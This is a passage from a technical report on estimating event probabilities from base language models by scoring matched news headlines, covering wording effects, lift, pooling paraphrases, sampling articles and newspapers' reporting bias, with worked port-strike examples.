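The models gave the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in about 80% of pairs. But when Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences and ignored the pairing, probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly. The chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one never exceeded 0.75 (guessing would give 0.5), even after they corrected for sentence length or word frequency.

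Hu and colleagues varied the form of a sentence while keeping its message fixed. A forecaster needs the reverse, so the port-strike headlines should differ in message but match in form. If they don't match, differences in style would probably hide the difference between events, just as unmatched sentences hid the effect of grammar. GPT-2 gave a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the correct "The moons emerge", presumably because people on Earth talk about one moon. This is a small but encouraging example of how what a sentence says about the world can outweigh a mistake in its form.

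Hu and colleagues need grammatical errors to be about equally likely whatever the message is. The forecaster, however, needs the exact headline to be about equally likely among the reports of each outcome. That assumption is less plausible, especially when one outcome is dramatic and can be reported from many angles, while the other is a quiet day at the port. Nobody has run the reversed experiment on news events.

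### Listing the outcomes

The Senate example needed a third headline for the case where the Senate never votes, because leaving out an outcome inflates the shares of the others. Suppose the forecaster had used "Port workers accept pay offer" as the only headline for no strike, and the 70% chance of no strike consists of a 45% chance of a deal and a 25% chance that the two sides extend their talks. The headlines then don't cover extended talks, so even with equal reporting and wording factors, the estimated chance of a strike rises from 30% to 30 / (30 + 45), or 40%.

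The likelihoods can't show that an outcome is missing, because they always sum to far less than one. Most of the probability goes to articles about other news. A forecaster can find omissions by generating a hundred headlines that begin "Port workers" under the dateline and sorting them by outcome. Some won't fit any of the listed outcomes. Wagner and Abend ask which outcome a text such as "probably heads" should count towards after a coin toss, and "Port strike looks likely" raises the same difficulty. It is better to leave such texts out, since they report someone's expectation and not the event.

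For questions with a long window, a headline dated at the end can miss an event that happened earlier. If the question were whether the workers strike at any time before July, "Port workers begin strike" under a July dateline would miss a strike that began in April, because a July newspaper would report that the strike was in its third month or had ended.

### Matching the headlines

The two port-strike headlines differ in only one word, whose position can be called the slot. Everything before the slot cancels, as the word "Senate" did in the budget example. Researchers widely use such pairs because log-probabilities also respond to word frequency, length and how a model splits text into tokens (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024, *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*).

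Kauf and colleagues found that matched pairs of sentences do bring out a model's knowledge of the world. When one sentence was possible and the other impossible, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", the seven-billion-parameter base versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT gave the possible one a higher probability in 93% to 97% of pairs. When the worse sentence was only unlikely, such as "The boy tutored the nanny", the models favored the better one in 71% to 82% of pairs, compared with 95% for people. Forecasting questions resemble the second kind of pair, since both outcomes are possible.

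Likelihoods can mislead even when two sentences differ by only one word. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* compared pairs such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the guest", which is odd but possible, and the same sentence ending in "medication", which is impossible. Every model tested did no better than chance, and often worse, on pairs where the impossible word was related to the topic and the possible one was not. Frequent words also had an advantage. In the Pythia family of models, performance on these pairs never rose above chance at any size.

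The words in the slot should therefore be about equally common and fit the subject equally well. "Begin" and "avert" both fit news about strikes, but "avert" is a much rarer word. Its rarity makes little difference to the forecast if newspapers regularly use it for strikes that don't happen, because the wording factor depends on how often the word appears in such reports. The rarity does matter if most of those reports use "call off" instead.

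Words before the slot can also tilt the result, even though their own probabilities cancel. Suppose, with invented figures, that both headlines start with "Picket lines", and that 10% of reports of a strike begin that way but only 1% of reports of an averted one do. Because of that tenfold difference, the model will give far more probability to a word in the slot that implies a strike. A neutral opening such as "Port workers" is safer.

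### Negation and length

The obvious way to match two headlines is to add "not" to one of them, as Sempere did. The extra word lowers that headline's likelihood, and the size of the drop is easiest to see in nats, the unit of surprisal based on natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and a difference of *x* nats between two headlines changes their likelihood ratio by a factor of *e*<sup>*x*</sup>.

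Suppose that the word "not" lowers a headline's log-likelihood by 3 nats, whatever the event's probability. This figure is assumed, because the searches for this report found no measurement of the effect. If the two outcomes are equally probable, the headline without "not" is then e³, or about 20, times as likely as the headline with it. Normalizing the two likelihoods gives an estimated probability of 20/21, or about 95%, for the event. The estimate would be 50% only if the event's own probability were about 5%.

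Much smaller differences also matter. The table shows the reading for a strike when the no-strike headline is harder to predict for reasons that have nothing to do with the event:

| Extra cost of the no-strike headline | Reading if a strike has a 50% chance | Reading if a strike has a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 62% | 41% |
| 1 nat | 73% | 54% |
| 2 nats | 88% | 76% |
| 3 nats | 95% | 90% |
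| 5 nats | 99% | 98% |

The net distortion in the port-strike example, a factor of 5/3, is only 0.51 nats. Grammar tests can tolerate biases of that size because their results depend only on which of two sentences is more probable. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), for example, counts a pair as correct whenever the sentence that follows the norm has the higher total log-probability. A forecaster also needs to know how much more probable one sentence is, so a model's success on such tests does not show that its odds are right.

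"Not" also changes the probability of the words after it. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) measures this effect as the log-probability of a target word after an affirmative opening minus its log-probability after the negated one. This effect is separate from the log-probability of "not" itself, and both contribute to a headline's total log-probability. The forecaster can avoid both by using a verb that newspapers use for the non-event, such as "avert", "postpone" or "call off".

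Dividing each headline's log-probability by its number of tokens adjusts for length, but the resulting average is no longer the probability of anything, and the three-factor formula does not hold for it. *Shades of Zero* (2025), a study of impossible and inconceivable events, uses this average because phrases that a model splits into more tokens tend to score lower. Hu and colleagues found that it separated unpaired sentences somewhat better than the total did.

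Suppose "Port workers begin strike" is four tokens with a total log-probability of −28 nats. The other headline is five tokens, because the model splits "avert" in two, and totals −30. The totals favour a strike by 2 nats, which gives a reading of 88%. The averages per token are −7 and −6, which give 27% if treated as log-likelihoods. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) compares totals, averages and scores corrected for how likely each answer is without the question, and reports that a model's apparent answers depend on which rule the researcher uses. A forecaster should use the total and treat length as part of the wording factor.

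### Which words to score

The words before the slot cancel, so the forecaster only has to decide whether to include the words after it. Kauf and colleagues compared the two options on 100 short passages. In one, the sentence "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" makes sense after a sentence about a girl dressing up as a canary for Halloween, but not after one about a cute child. Base models gave the key word (here "beak") a higher probability in the sensible context in 97% to 99% of passages, but gave the whole sentence a higher probability there in only 76% to 79%. Once a surprising word had appeared, the models quickly adjusted, and the words after it could even be more probable in the context that made no sense.

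For a headline, this suggests that words after the slot add noise but little information about the event. The simplest solution is to put the slot as late as the sentence allows.

An older experiment seems to support the opposite approach. In *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, Trinh and Le (2018) used language models to work out what a pronoun refers to, such as whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". They replaced the pronoun with each candidate and scored either the full sentence (full scoring) or only the words after the candidate (partial scoring). On a set of 273 questions, a word-level model got 56.4% right with partial scoring and 53.8% with full scoring. On a smaller set of 60 questions, full scoring did better, by 60.0% to 53.3%.

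Partial scoring helps there because it leaves out how common each candidate is and measures only how natural each one makes the rest of the sentence. A forecaster, however, wants to know the probability of the outcome word itself. Scoring only what follows "begin" or "avert" would measure how well the remaining words fit each outcome and discard most of the evidence about which outcome is more probable.

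If the forecaster stops scoring at the last word of the headline, the likelihood also covers every longer text that starts with those words. For example, the likelihood of "Port workers strike" includes that of "Port workers strike deal", which reports the opposite outcome. The forecaster should also score the line break that ends the headline, so that only the complete headline counts.

The same thing happens inside words. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, explain that most models attach the space between two words to the start of the second. GPT-2 splits "matron" into "mat" and "ron", so after "I was a" the word "matron" can never have a higher probability than "mat", even though it makes more sense. The score for "mat" is reduced only at the next word, which has a lower probability because the model gave some of it to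 "ron". Scoring the line break after the final word also captures this reduction.

### Headline or full article

A full article gives differences in style more room to accumulate than a headline does, even though it may seem to offer more evidence. The event odds in the port-strike example are 3 to 7, a gap of 0.85 nats. Suppose we write a 500-token article for each outcome, and one is slightly more ornate, so its average negative log-likelihood is 0.05 nats per token higher. The two articles' log-likelihoods then differ by 25 nats, a factor of about 70 billion in likelihood. To keep the effect of style smaller than that of the event, the averages would have to match to within 0.002 nats per token, which nobody could achieve by careful writing.

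The same style difference of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 0.25 nats over a five-token headline, or a factor of 1.3. Real headlines will often differ by more than that per token, so they also need matching. This argument is an inference from the arithmetic, since no published experiment has compared headlines with full articles for forecasting. It applies only to scored text, so neutral background above the headline can be any length.

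### Where the prompt ends

The last design choice is where the header stops and the scored text starts. Models learn from text that a tokenizer has already split into tokens, so they give very low probabilities to splits the tokenizer would never produce. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small Llama model and the phrase "natural language processing". When the prompt stops at "processin", the model gives the missing "g" a probability of only 0.002, because the whole word is a single token in its training data. In the paper's main experiments, prompts that stopped partway through a token cut the probability of the right continuation about a thousandfold.

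In English, a forecaster can avoid the problem by ending the header with a complete word or line and no trailing space. This is harder in other languages. Xu and colleagues found that, depending on the model, 14% to 25% of word boundaries fall inside a token in Chinese text and 3% to 38% do in German.

The error does not necessarily cancel between two headlines. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) defines the problem as a change in the relative probability of two texts when words or spaces they share move into the prompt. That relative probability is the ratio a forecaster uses. A forecaster can test for the problem by scoring "Port workers begin strike" and "Port workers avert strike" in full, then moving "Port workers" into the header and scoring only the rest. If the ratio changes, the split is causing the error.

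### The procedure

Putting these choices together gives the following steps:

1. Fix the question and its deadline, and choose a dateline just after the deadline.
2. List outcomes that exclude one another and cover every possibility. Generate some headlines on the subject to look for missing ones.
3. Write one headline for each outcome as a report of something that has happened. Use the same words except in one short slot near the end, avoid "not", and choose slot words that newspapers would use for that outcome.
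4. Join the header, the headline and a closing line break into one text for each outcome, and run the tokenizer on the whole text at once. Check that the header produces the same tokens every time.
5. Add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens after the header, including the line break.
6. Subtract the highest total from each of the others, raise e to the power of each result, and divide by the sum. With totals of −31.00 for a strike and −30.66 for no strike, the differences are −0.34 and 0, the exponentials are 0.71 and 1, and the reading is 42%.
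7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with several other sentence frames, and keep every result.

The likelihood of a long text can be too small for a computer to store. The subtraction in step 6 avoids this problem without changing the ratios.

The last step gives a first idea of how far to trust the estimate. The event probability and the reporting factors do not depend on how the forecaster phrases the headlines, so if three frames give 25%, 42% and 70%, the spread comes from the wording factors or from inconsistencies in the model's predictions. Close agreement would be less informative, because all the frames share the same reporting factors and could be wrong by the same amount.

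## Correcting for wording and for many ways of saying the same thing

Different sentence frames can give different probability estimates for the same event because each frame covers only one of the many headlines that could report it. A forecaster can try to correct for this by dividing each headline's likelihood by how likely that headline is in general, or by adding the likelihoods of many headlines for each outcome.

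### Surface-form competition

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave the problem its name. A model divides a fixed amount of probability among all possible strings, so "computer" and "PC" take probability from each other even where they mean the same thing. One of the paper's examples asks, "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?", with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A person easily picks "Whirlpool bath", but a model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", which is not an option, and that probability isn't counted toward "Whirlpool bath" when it is compared with "Puddle".

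The effect can be large. After "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. If these are natural logarithms, the first phrase is about 55 times as likely as the second, though they explain the closing equally well. If the headlines for two equally likely events differed by that much, the estimate for one event would be 98% instead of 50%.

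Holtzman and colleagues' correction divides the likelihood of an answer by its likelihood in a neutral context:

lift = P(text | full context) / P(text | neutral context)

The logarithm of this ratio is a form of pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how strongly two things are associated. For the bar question, the full context is "The bar closed because" and the neutral context is just "because". A rare phrase has a low likelihood in both contexts, so its rarity cancels in the ratio. The neutral context can't be empty, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave erratic likelihoods to sentences with nothing before them.

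They compared lift with other scoring rules on 16 sets of multiple-choice questions, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. Depending on the size, lift had the best or joint best accuracy on 62% to 87% of the sets. The largest GPT-3 model gave these results:

| Test | Total likelihood | Average per token | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
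| Cause and effect (COPA) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| Endings for a passage (HellaSwag) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

Lift did worse than total likelihood on the last two tests. In HellaSwag, the wrong endings are often strange sentences in any context, and dividing by a neutral likelihood removes that clue. In ARC Easy, many right answers are stock phrases, which the division penalizes. The ARC Easy problem is a concern for forecasting, because the likelier outcome of a news story is often the usual one, reported in the usual words.

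To check that competition between phrasings was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the cause-and-effect questions. They put each candidate answer first ("It was 3 AM so") and scored the same following words ("the bar closed") every time, so phrasings couldn't compete. The log-probability of "the bar closed" was about −12 after both "3 AM" and "3:30AM". But total likelihood was more accurate on the reversed questions than on the originals for only four of the eight model sizes, and for the two largest models, lift on the originals was more than five points better than any rule on the reversed questions. So competition between phrasings explains part of the gain from lift, but probably not all of it.

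### When competition can change the answer

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, wanted to measure competition directly. The ideal measure would add up the probability of every synonym of every answer, but nobody can list all the synonyms, so they measured the total probability of the listed answers instead. The remaining probability is the most that unlisted synonyms could hold.

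This gives a test of whether competition could have changed the model's choice. It could not have if

1 − (total probability of the listed answers) < P(top answer) − P(second answer)

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The remaining 0.10 is smaller than the 0.20 gap between them, so even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that answer would reach only 0.45 and remain less likely than "whirlpool bath".

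With two listed strings, the condition holds only when the top string has a probability above one half. Headlines fall far below that. The port-strike totals of −31.00 and −30.66 nats correspond to likelihoods of about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the two headlines together have less than a ten-trillionth of the probability. Almost all the rest is on articles about other subjects, which don't affect the forecast. But the condition doesn't distinguish those articles from unlisted reports of a strike, so it can never show that a headline forecast is safe.

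Even short quiz answers rarely meet this condition. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested three base models, Meta's OPT 30B and two sizes of GPT-3. When the prompt contained only the question, the listed answers received between 0.05% and 1.3% of the probability on average. With up to eight worked examples in the prompt, they received more, but the condition still held for at most about 7% of questions.

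Showing a model the list of answers can put far more of its probability on those answers, but it sometimes makes the model much less accurate. On the common-sense questions, with eight worked examples, OPT 30B got 64.0% right when it saw only the question. When it also saw the answers labelled A to E and was scored on the letters, the share of its probability on the listed options rose from 8.7% to 98.9%, but its accuracy fell to 20.8%, about what guessing would give. The larger GPT-3 model gained about three percentage points from the same change on a broad exam-style test.

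For base models, Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend leaving the answers out of the prompt and using lift. In forecasting, leaving them out also keeps the prompt similar to a real newspaper page, which wouldn't list the possible headlines before printing one.

### A later test with matched models

These experiments used models that are now several generations old, and they judged scoring rules by accuracy, which can change for reasons unrelated to wording. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues at Meta (2026) ran a cleaner test by training models from scratch on differently worded versions of the same documents. One model was trained on English web text, a second on a Spanish translation of it, and a third on the same English text after it had been translated into Spanish and back. The models had the same facts available, so a difference in their scores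 should come mostly from phrasing.

The two English models, each with a billion parameters, should have scored about the same. With ordinary likelihood scoring, the model trained on the original text led by 2.3 points on ARC Easy and 4.4 points on HellaSwag. When Janeiro and colleagues instead gave each answer the score of its most likely paraphrase, the gap on ARC Easy shrank to 0.1 points, and the other model led by 1.3 points on HellaSwag.

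Lift narrowed the gap between the English and Spanish models much less. On ARC Easy, the English model led by 5.3 points under total likelihood and by 4.4 points under lift, and lift lowered the English model's accuracy from 71.6% to 61.2%. This is the best current evidence on the correction, and it suggests that dividing by a neutral likelihood leaves most of the wording effect. It comes from one test set and small models, although Janeiro and colleagues found similar sensitivity to phrasing in open models of 70 and 120 billion parameters.

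Small changes in average accuracy can also hide many changes in individual answers. On ARC Easy, switching the English model to the best-paraphrase rule lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points, but it corrected 102 wrong answers and made 149 right answers wrong. These 251 reversals are more relevant to a forecaster, who cares about individual questions.

### What dividing does to a forecast

Lift has a further problem that multiple-choice tests mostly conceal. Suppose the neutral context for the port strike is the newspaper's name with no date. Using the same invented units as before, the two headlines might score as follows:

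| Headline | Score under the dateline | Neutral score | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port workers begin strike | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Port workers avert strike | 4.2 | 4.2 | 1.0 |

Dividing each lift by their sum gives 60% for a strike, twice the model's true probability of 30%.

The three-factor formula shows where the error comes from. A neutral score also contains an event probability, a reporting factor and a wording factor. If the reporting and wording factors are the same in both contexts, they cancel, which is the purpose of the division. But the base rate, meaning how often such disputes end in a strike, cancels too:

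lift ratio = event odds under the dateline / event odds in the neutral context

The neutral scores of 2.0 and 4.2 imply strike odds of 2 to 7, or about 22%. With the dateline, the odds are 3 to 7. The lift ratio of 1.5 therefore means that the dated context raises the odds of a strike by half from their usual level, but it doesn't measure that level. The 60% would be the right forecast only if a strike and a settlement had been equally likely to begin with.

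The distortion is worst for outcomes that are nearly certain. If an outcome is 98% likely in the neutral context and 99% likely under the dateline, its lift is 1.01, while the alternative falls from 2% to 1% and has a lift of 0.5. Normalizing the lifts gives the nearly certain outcome a probability of only 67%. Wiegreffe and colleagues noticed a related effect in quizzes, where an answer that suits many different questions gets an artificially low score. They also note that lifts can exceed 1, and that turning them into a proper probability distribution would require summing over every possible string.

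In one of Holtzman and colleagues' own tests, the base rate alone gave more accurate answers than either score that used the evidence. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters got 62.2% right when they ignored the passage and chose answers by neutral likelihood. Choosing by total likelihood got 58.5% right, and choosing by lift got 53.5%.

A forecaster can restore the base rate by multiplying its odds by the lift. If records show that 22% of comparable port disputes ended in strikes, the odds are 2 to 7, and 1.5 × 2/7 gives odds of 3 to 7, which is the correct 30%. This is a sensible way to use lift because it takes the base rate from records of events and uses the model only to estimate how the present case differs. However, the result depends on the base rate. A base rate of 15% would give a forecast of 21%, and a base rate of 30% would give 39%.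 The forecaster also needs the base rate for the same class of events that the neutral context describes, and a newspaper's name with no date does not define that class very precisely.

The wording factor can also fail to cancel. Newspapers mostly use "avert strike" just after a deadline, so the phrase may account for a larger share of reports under a 2 July dateline than in undated news. Suppose its wording factor is 6 per thousand under the dateline but 3 in the neutral context. The neutral score for no strike then falls to 2.1, the lift for no strike rises to 2.0, and the forecast after restoring the correct base rate drops from 30% to 18%. Trying several neutral contexts, such as a dateline from the previous year or the same page without its background items, would show how much the forecast depends on the choice of context.

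### Scoring the date instead

Duderstadt and Helm (2026) use a similar division in *A Model of the Language Process* to recover what a model has learned about time. Their model, TLM-1, fills in blanks using the words on both sides. To build it, they trained an existing model further on about 750 million words of American English from 1990 to 2019. Each text began with a token for its year, which they regularly hid during training so that the model also learned to date documents.

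The obvious way to query TLM-1 is to set the year and read off the probabilities for the blank. With "President [MASK] made a speech today", where [MASK] is the blank, this gave "Obama" as the likeliest name for every year. Duderstadt and Helm blame uneven training data or the original model, which had learned from undated text. So they rewrote the query using Bayes' rule:

P(fill | context, year) = [P(year | fill, context) / P(year | context)] × P(fill | context)

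They get the first term in the brackets by filling in the name and asking the model for the year, and the second by hiding both the name and the year. The last term is the prior, the probability of each name when the year is unknown, and it unfairly favors "Obama". They replace it with a uniform prior, which gives equal weight to a short list of plausible names and zero to all others. With the top four names on the list, the method recovered each president's term in office.

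An example with invented figures shows how much the prior matters. Suppose that, ignoring the year, the model gives "Obama" a probability of 0.90 and "Clinton" 0.01. Given the sentence completed with each name, it gives the year 1995 a probability of 0.002 for "Obama" and 0.12 for "Clinton". With the model's own prior, the products are 0.0018 and 0.0012, so "Obama" gets 60%. With a uniform prior, "Clinton" gets 98%.

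The bracketed fraction is a lift, with the year as the added context. Using a uniform prior over the names is therefore the same as normalizing the lifts in the port strike example. It works for presidents because the year favours the right name by 60 to 1 in this example, so almost any prior would work. In the port strike example the evidence is only 1.5 to 1, so the answer depends mostly on the prior.

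TLM-1 can't forecast later years, such as 2027, because it has year tokens only for 1990 to 2019. Duderstadt and Helm found that the model's internal representations of these years lie along a curve in almost perfect chronological order, and they conjecture that extending the curve past 2019 could predict future language. They have not tested this, and it would probably capture only gradual trends, as Li and Flanigan's method did.

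A forecaster could run a similar query on an ordinary base model by putting the date after the headline, as some web pages do. The forecaster would score "2 July 2027" once after "Port workers begin strike" and once after "Port workers avert strike". As in the reversed questions about the bar, the scored string is the same each time, so the two headlines don't compete for probability. For a consistent model, the ratio of the two likelihoods equals the lift ratio when the neutral context leaves out the date. This method also needs a base rate, and nobody has tried it on news.

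### Adding up the paraphrases

Pooling, in which the forecaster writes many headlines for each outcome and adds their likelihoods, keeps the base rate. If the list contained every headline that could report a strike, the wording factor would be 1, because every report of a strike would use one of them. Pooling combines the likelihoods of sentences such as "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents", which Hu and colleagues count as separate messages.

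The paraphrases don't need to be equally likely. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a study of how to compare language models across languages, argues that paraphrases usually carry slightly different information, so there is no theoretical reason to expect a model to give them similar probabilities. "Dockers walk out after pay talks fail" gives more detail than "Port workers begin strike", but both belong in the pool because both report a strike.

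There are several ways to combine the scores. Suppose three headlines for one outcome have log-likelihoods of −28, −30 and −40 nats:

| Rule | Combined score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the likelihoods | −27.87 | Probability that one of the three headlines appears |
| Highest likelihood | −28.00 | Probability of the best headline alone |
| Average of the log-likelihoods | −32.67 | No probability at all |

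The sum is the right choice for a forecast because a text can begin with only one complete headline, so the probabilities of different headlines add. With the average, a single clumsy paraphrase lowers an outcome's score. Janeiro and colleagues compared these three rules on their English and Spanish models. On the ARC questions, the average left gaps of 4.1 to 6.0 points, the sum 0.6 to 1.4, and the maximum 0.3 to 0.5. They prefer the maximum because they want to test whether a model has learned a fact in any wording. A forecaster who used it would still underestimate outcomes that newspapers can report in many equally good ways.

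Their method for producing paraphrases carries over well to headlines. They had an assistant model write five alternatives for each answer, varying the length, word order and vocabulary, then removed duplicates and any paraphrase that also matched a different answer. Their models tended to score short, standard phrases higher than longer descriptions. For example, "streak test" scored higher than a description of dragging a mineral across a tile. A pool of headlines should therefore contain stock news phrases as well as fuller ones. The extra computation was modest. Scoring six versions of every answer roughly tripled the text and raised the running time for their largest model from 23 to 55 seconds on eight high-end processors.

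More paraphrases helped steadily. On ARC Easy, the gap between the English and Spanish models fell from 2.3 points with one version of each answer to 0.5 with 13. Headlines are longer and more varied than quiz answers, so they will probably need many more paraphrases.

Pooling also raises a question that quizzes don't: how much of each outcome's reporting the list covers. Here is how the port-strike reading would change as the forecaster adds headlines, with invented coverage figures:

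| Headlines per outcome | Share of strike reports covered | Share of no-strike reports covered | Reading for a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 42% |
| 10 | 2% | 4% | 52% |
| 100 | 20% | 28% | 60% |
| All possible | 100% | 100% | 68% |

The estimate rises from 42% to 68%, going from 12 points too high to 38 points too high. Each step corrects the wording bias more fully but makes the forecast worse, because the wording bias had been offsetting part of the fivefold reporting bias.

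Equal numbers of paraphrases do not guarantee a fair comparison. In the table, ten headlines per outcome cover twice as large a share of the no-strike reporting as of the strike reporting, because an averted strike has fewer possible headlines. To equalize the coverage, the forecaster would have to add more strike headlines than no-strike ones, and would need to estimate how much each list misses.

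### Generating articles and counting outcomes

Sampling avoids the need to list phrasings. The forecaster has the model write a few hundred articles under the dateline, at a temperature of 1, and sorts them by the outcome they report. Each phrasing tends to appear in proportion to its probability under the model, so the counts pool over all possible wordings. The background in the prompt has to mention the dispute, or nearly all the articles will be about something else, but it must not hint at the result.

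The estimate has a sampling error. If the true share of strike articles is *p* and the forecaster has *n* relevant articles, the standard error of the measured share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 200, this is 0.032, or about 3 percentage points, so the measured share would fall between about 24% and 36% in 95 of 100 repetitions. That is accurate enough for many purposes. Rare outcomes are much more expensive:

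| True share | Expected count in 200 articles | Standard error with 200 articles | Articles needed for a standard error of one tenth of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 3.2 points | 233 |
| 10% | 20 | 2.1 points | 900 |
| 1% | 2 | 0.7 points | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.2 points | 99,900 |

With a 1% outcome, there is a 13% chance that 200 articles will contain no example at all, and the forecaster would report zero.

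Sorting errors add to the problem. Suppose an assistant model does the sorting and puts 5% of articles in the wrong category. A true share of 30% is then measured as 32%, which does little harm. A true share of 1% is measured as 5.9%, and generating more articles does not reduce this error.

Scoring a written headline, by contrast, takes one pass through the model whether the headline has a likelihood of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻²⁰. Some methods also estimate rare outputs better than plain sampling does. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found that importance sampling beat both plain sampling and a method that extrapolates from the model's internal activity. Importance sampling deliberately searches for cases that produce the rare output, then corrects for having done so. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026)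 studies the same problem for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, where plain sampling is impractical. Both papers estimate how often a random input makes one particular token the model's top prediction, so their methods don't apply directly to counting articles.

The forecaster can estimate the total likelihood of all strike headlines by adding a line to the background that makes a strike very likely and generating headlines from that. They then weight each headline by its likelihood without the added line divided by its likelihood with it. For example, a headline with a likelihood of 0.0001 without the line and 0.02 with it gets a weight of 0.005. The average weight, counting zero for headlines that don't report a strike, estimates the total under the ordinary dateline. The forecaster can repeat this for the other outcome and compare the two totals. In theory the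 method takes little compute, like scoring, and covers many wordings, like sampling. However, a few headlines with very large weights can dominate the average, and no one has published a trial on news.

The nearest existing experiment to counting outcomes is from Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*. In spring 2023 they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data officially ended in September 2021, write scenes of a family watching the Academy Awards of March 2022. They gave the nominees in the prompt, collected 100 scenes for each award, and counted who won:

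| Award | Actual winner | Share of GPT-3.5 scenes | Share of GPT-4 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting Actor | Troy Kotsur | 2% | 100% |
| Actor | Will Smith | 80% | 97% |
| Supporting Actress | Ariana DeBose | 73% | 99% |
| Actress | Jessica Chastain | Another nominee had 69% | 42% |
| Picture | *CODA* | 0% | 18% |

GPT-4's top answer was the real winner in all four acting categories, but these shares look far too extreme as probabilities. The other awards that usually predict the Oscars all took place after the official cutoff, so a forecaster with the same information could hardly have been 100% sure that Kotsur would win. GPT-3.5 gave a share almost as high, 83%, to J. K. Simmons, who lost. Both models were assistants, and Wiegreffe and colleagues' results suggest that such models concentrate their probability much more than base models do.

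GPT-4 may also have seen the results in its training data, since it came out a year after the ceremony. Pham and Cunningham checked for later knowledge by asking about basketball results, lottery numbers and box-office figures from 2022. The models failed to answer correctly, which makes a leak less likely without ruling it out. Even without a leak, five awards from a single evening are too few to test calibration.

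*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025), a revised version of the superforecaster comparison described earlier, tested storytelling in a larger trial. Models wrote a conversation between two famous forecasters, set on the day a question was settled. On questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, OpenAI's o3 did worse with these scripts (a Brier score of 0.199) than when asked directly (0.135). Each script led to one forecast, and Lu combined five of these forecasts rather than counting outcomes. The result is evidence against having assistants tell stories, but it doesn't show how well a tally of a base model's articles would do.

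For the port strike, the tally would have the same flaw as the complete pool of headlines. With 200 relevant articles, the forecaster would measure a share of about 68%, give or take 3 points, and with 10,000 the sampling error would fall below half a point. The larger sample would not correct the bias, because each imagined strike would still contribute five articles to the count.

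## Correcting for what newspapers choose to report

Even with every possible headline counted, the estimated probability of a port strike is 68% when the true probability is 30%, because a strike produces five times as many articles as an averted one.

A base model inherits this imbalance because it learns from documents rather than events. Suppose 1,000 port disputes end in 300 strikes and 700 settlements, and newspapers print 1,500 articles about the strikes and 700 about the settlements. Then 68% of the articles report a strike, and a model that predicts newspapers perfectly will put 68% of its probability on strikes. Wagner and Abend point out that removing such a bias from token probabilities would mean changing the training data or the training objective. A forecaster with a finished model can't do that, but can look for questions and documents where the imbalance is small, or measure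 the imbalance and divide it out.

### Why coverage differs from events

Researchers who extract general knowledge from text ran into this problem before large language models existed. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Won the race" was more than six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners. They also set mentions of crashes beside US accident figures for 2006:

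| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The last column divides the mentions by the crashes. The result is a crude reporting factor, because some of the mentions in web text are of crashes from other years, other countries and films.

Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons for such gaps. People leave out what readers can take for granted, so nobody writes that the port opened as usual. They also write about what interests them, however rare it is. But rarity alone doesn't determine what gets reported. A report on a forest fire will mention the homes that burned even if everyone expected homes to burn, while a scratch on someone's arm goes unmentioned however unusual it is. So a forecaster can't work out a reporting factor from how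 surprising an outcome would be, and has to count articles.

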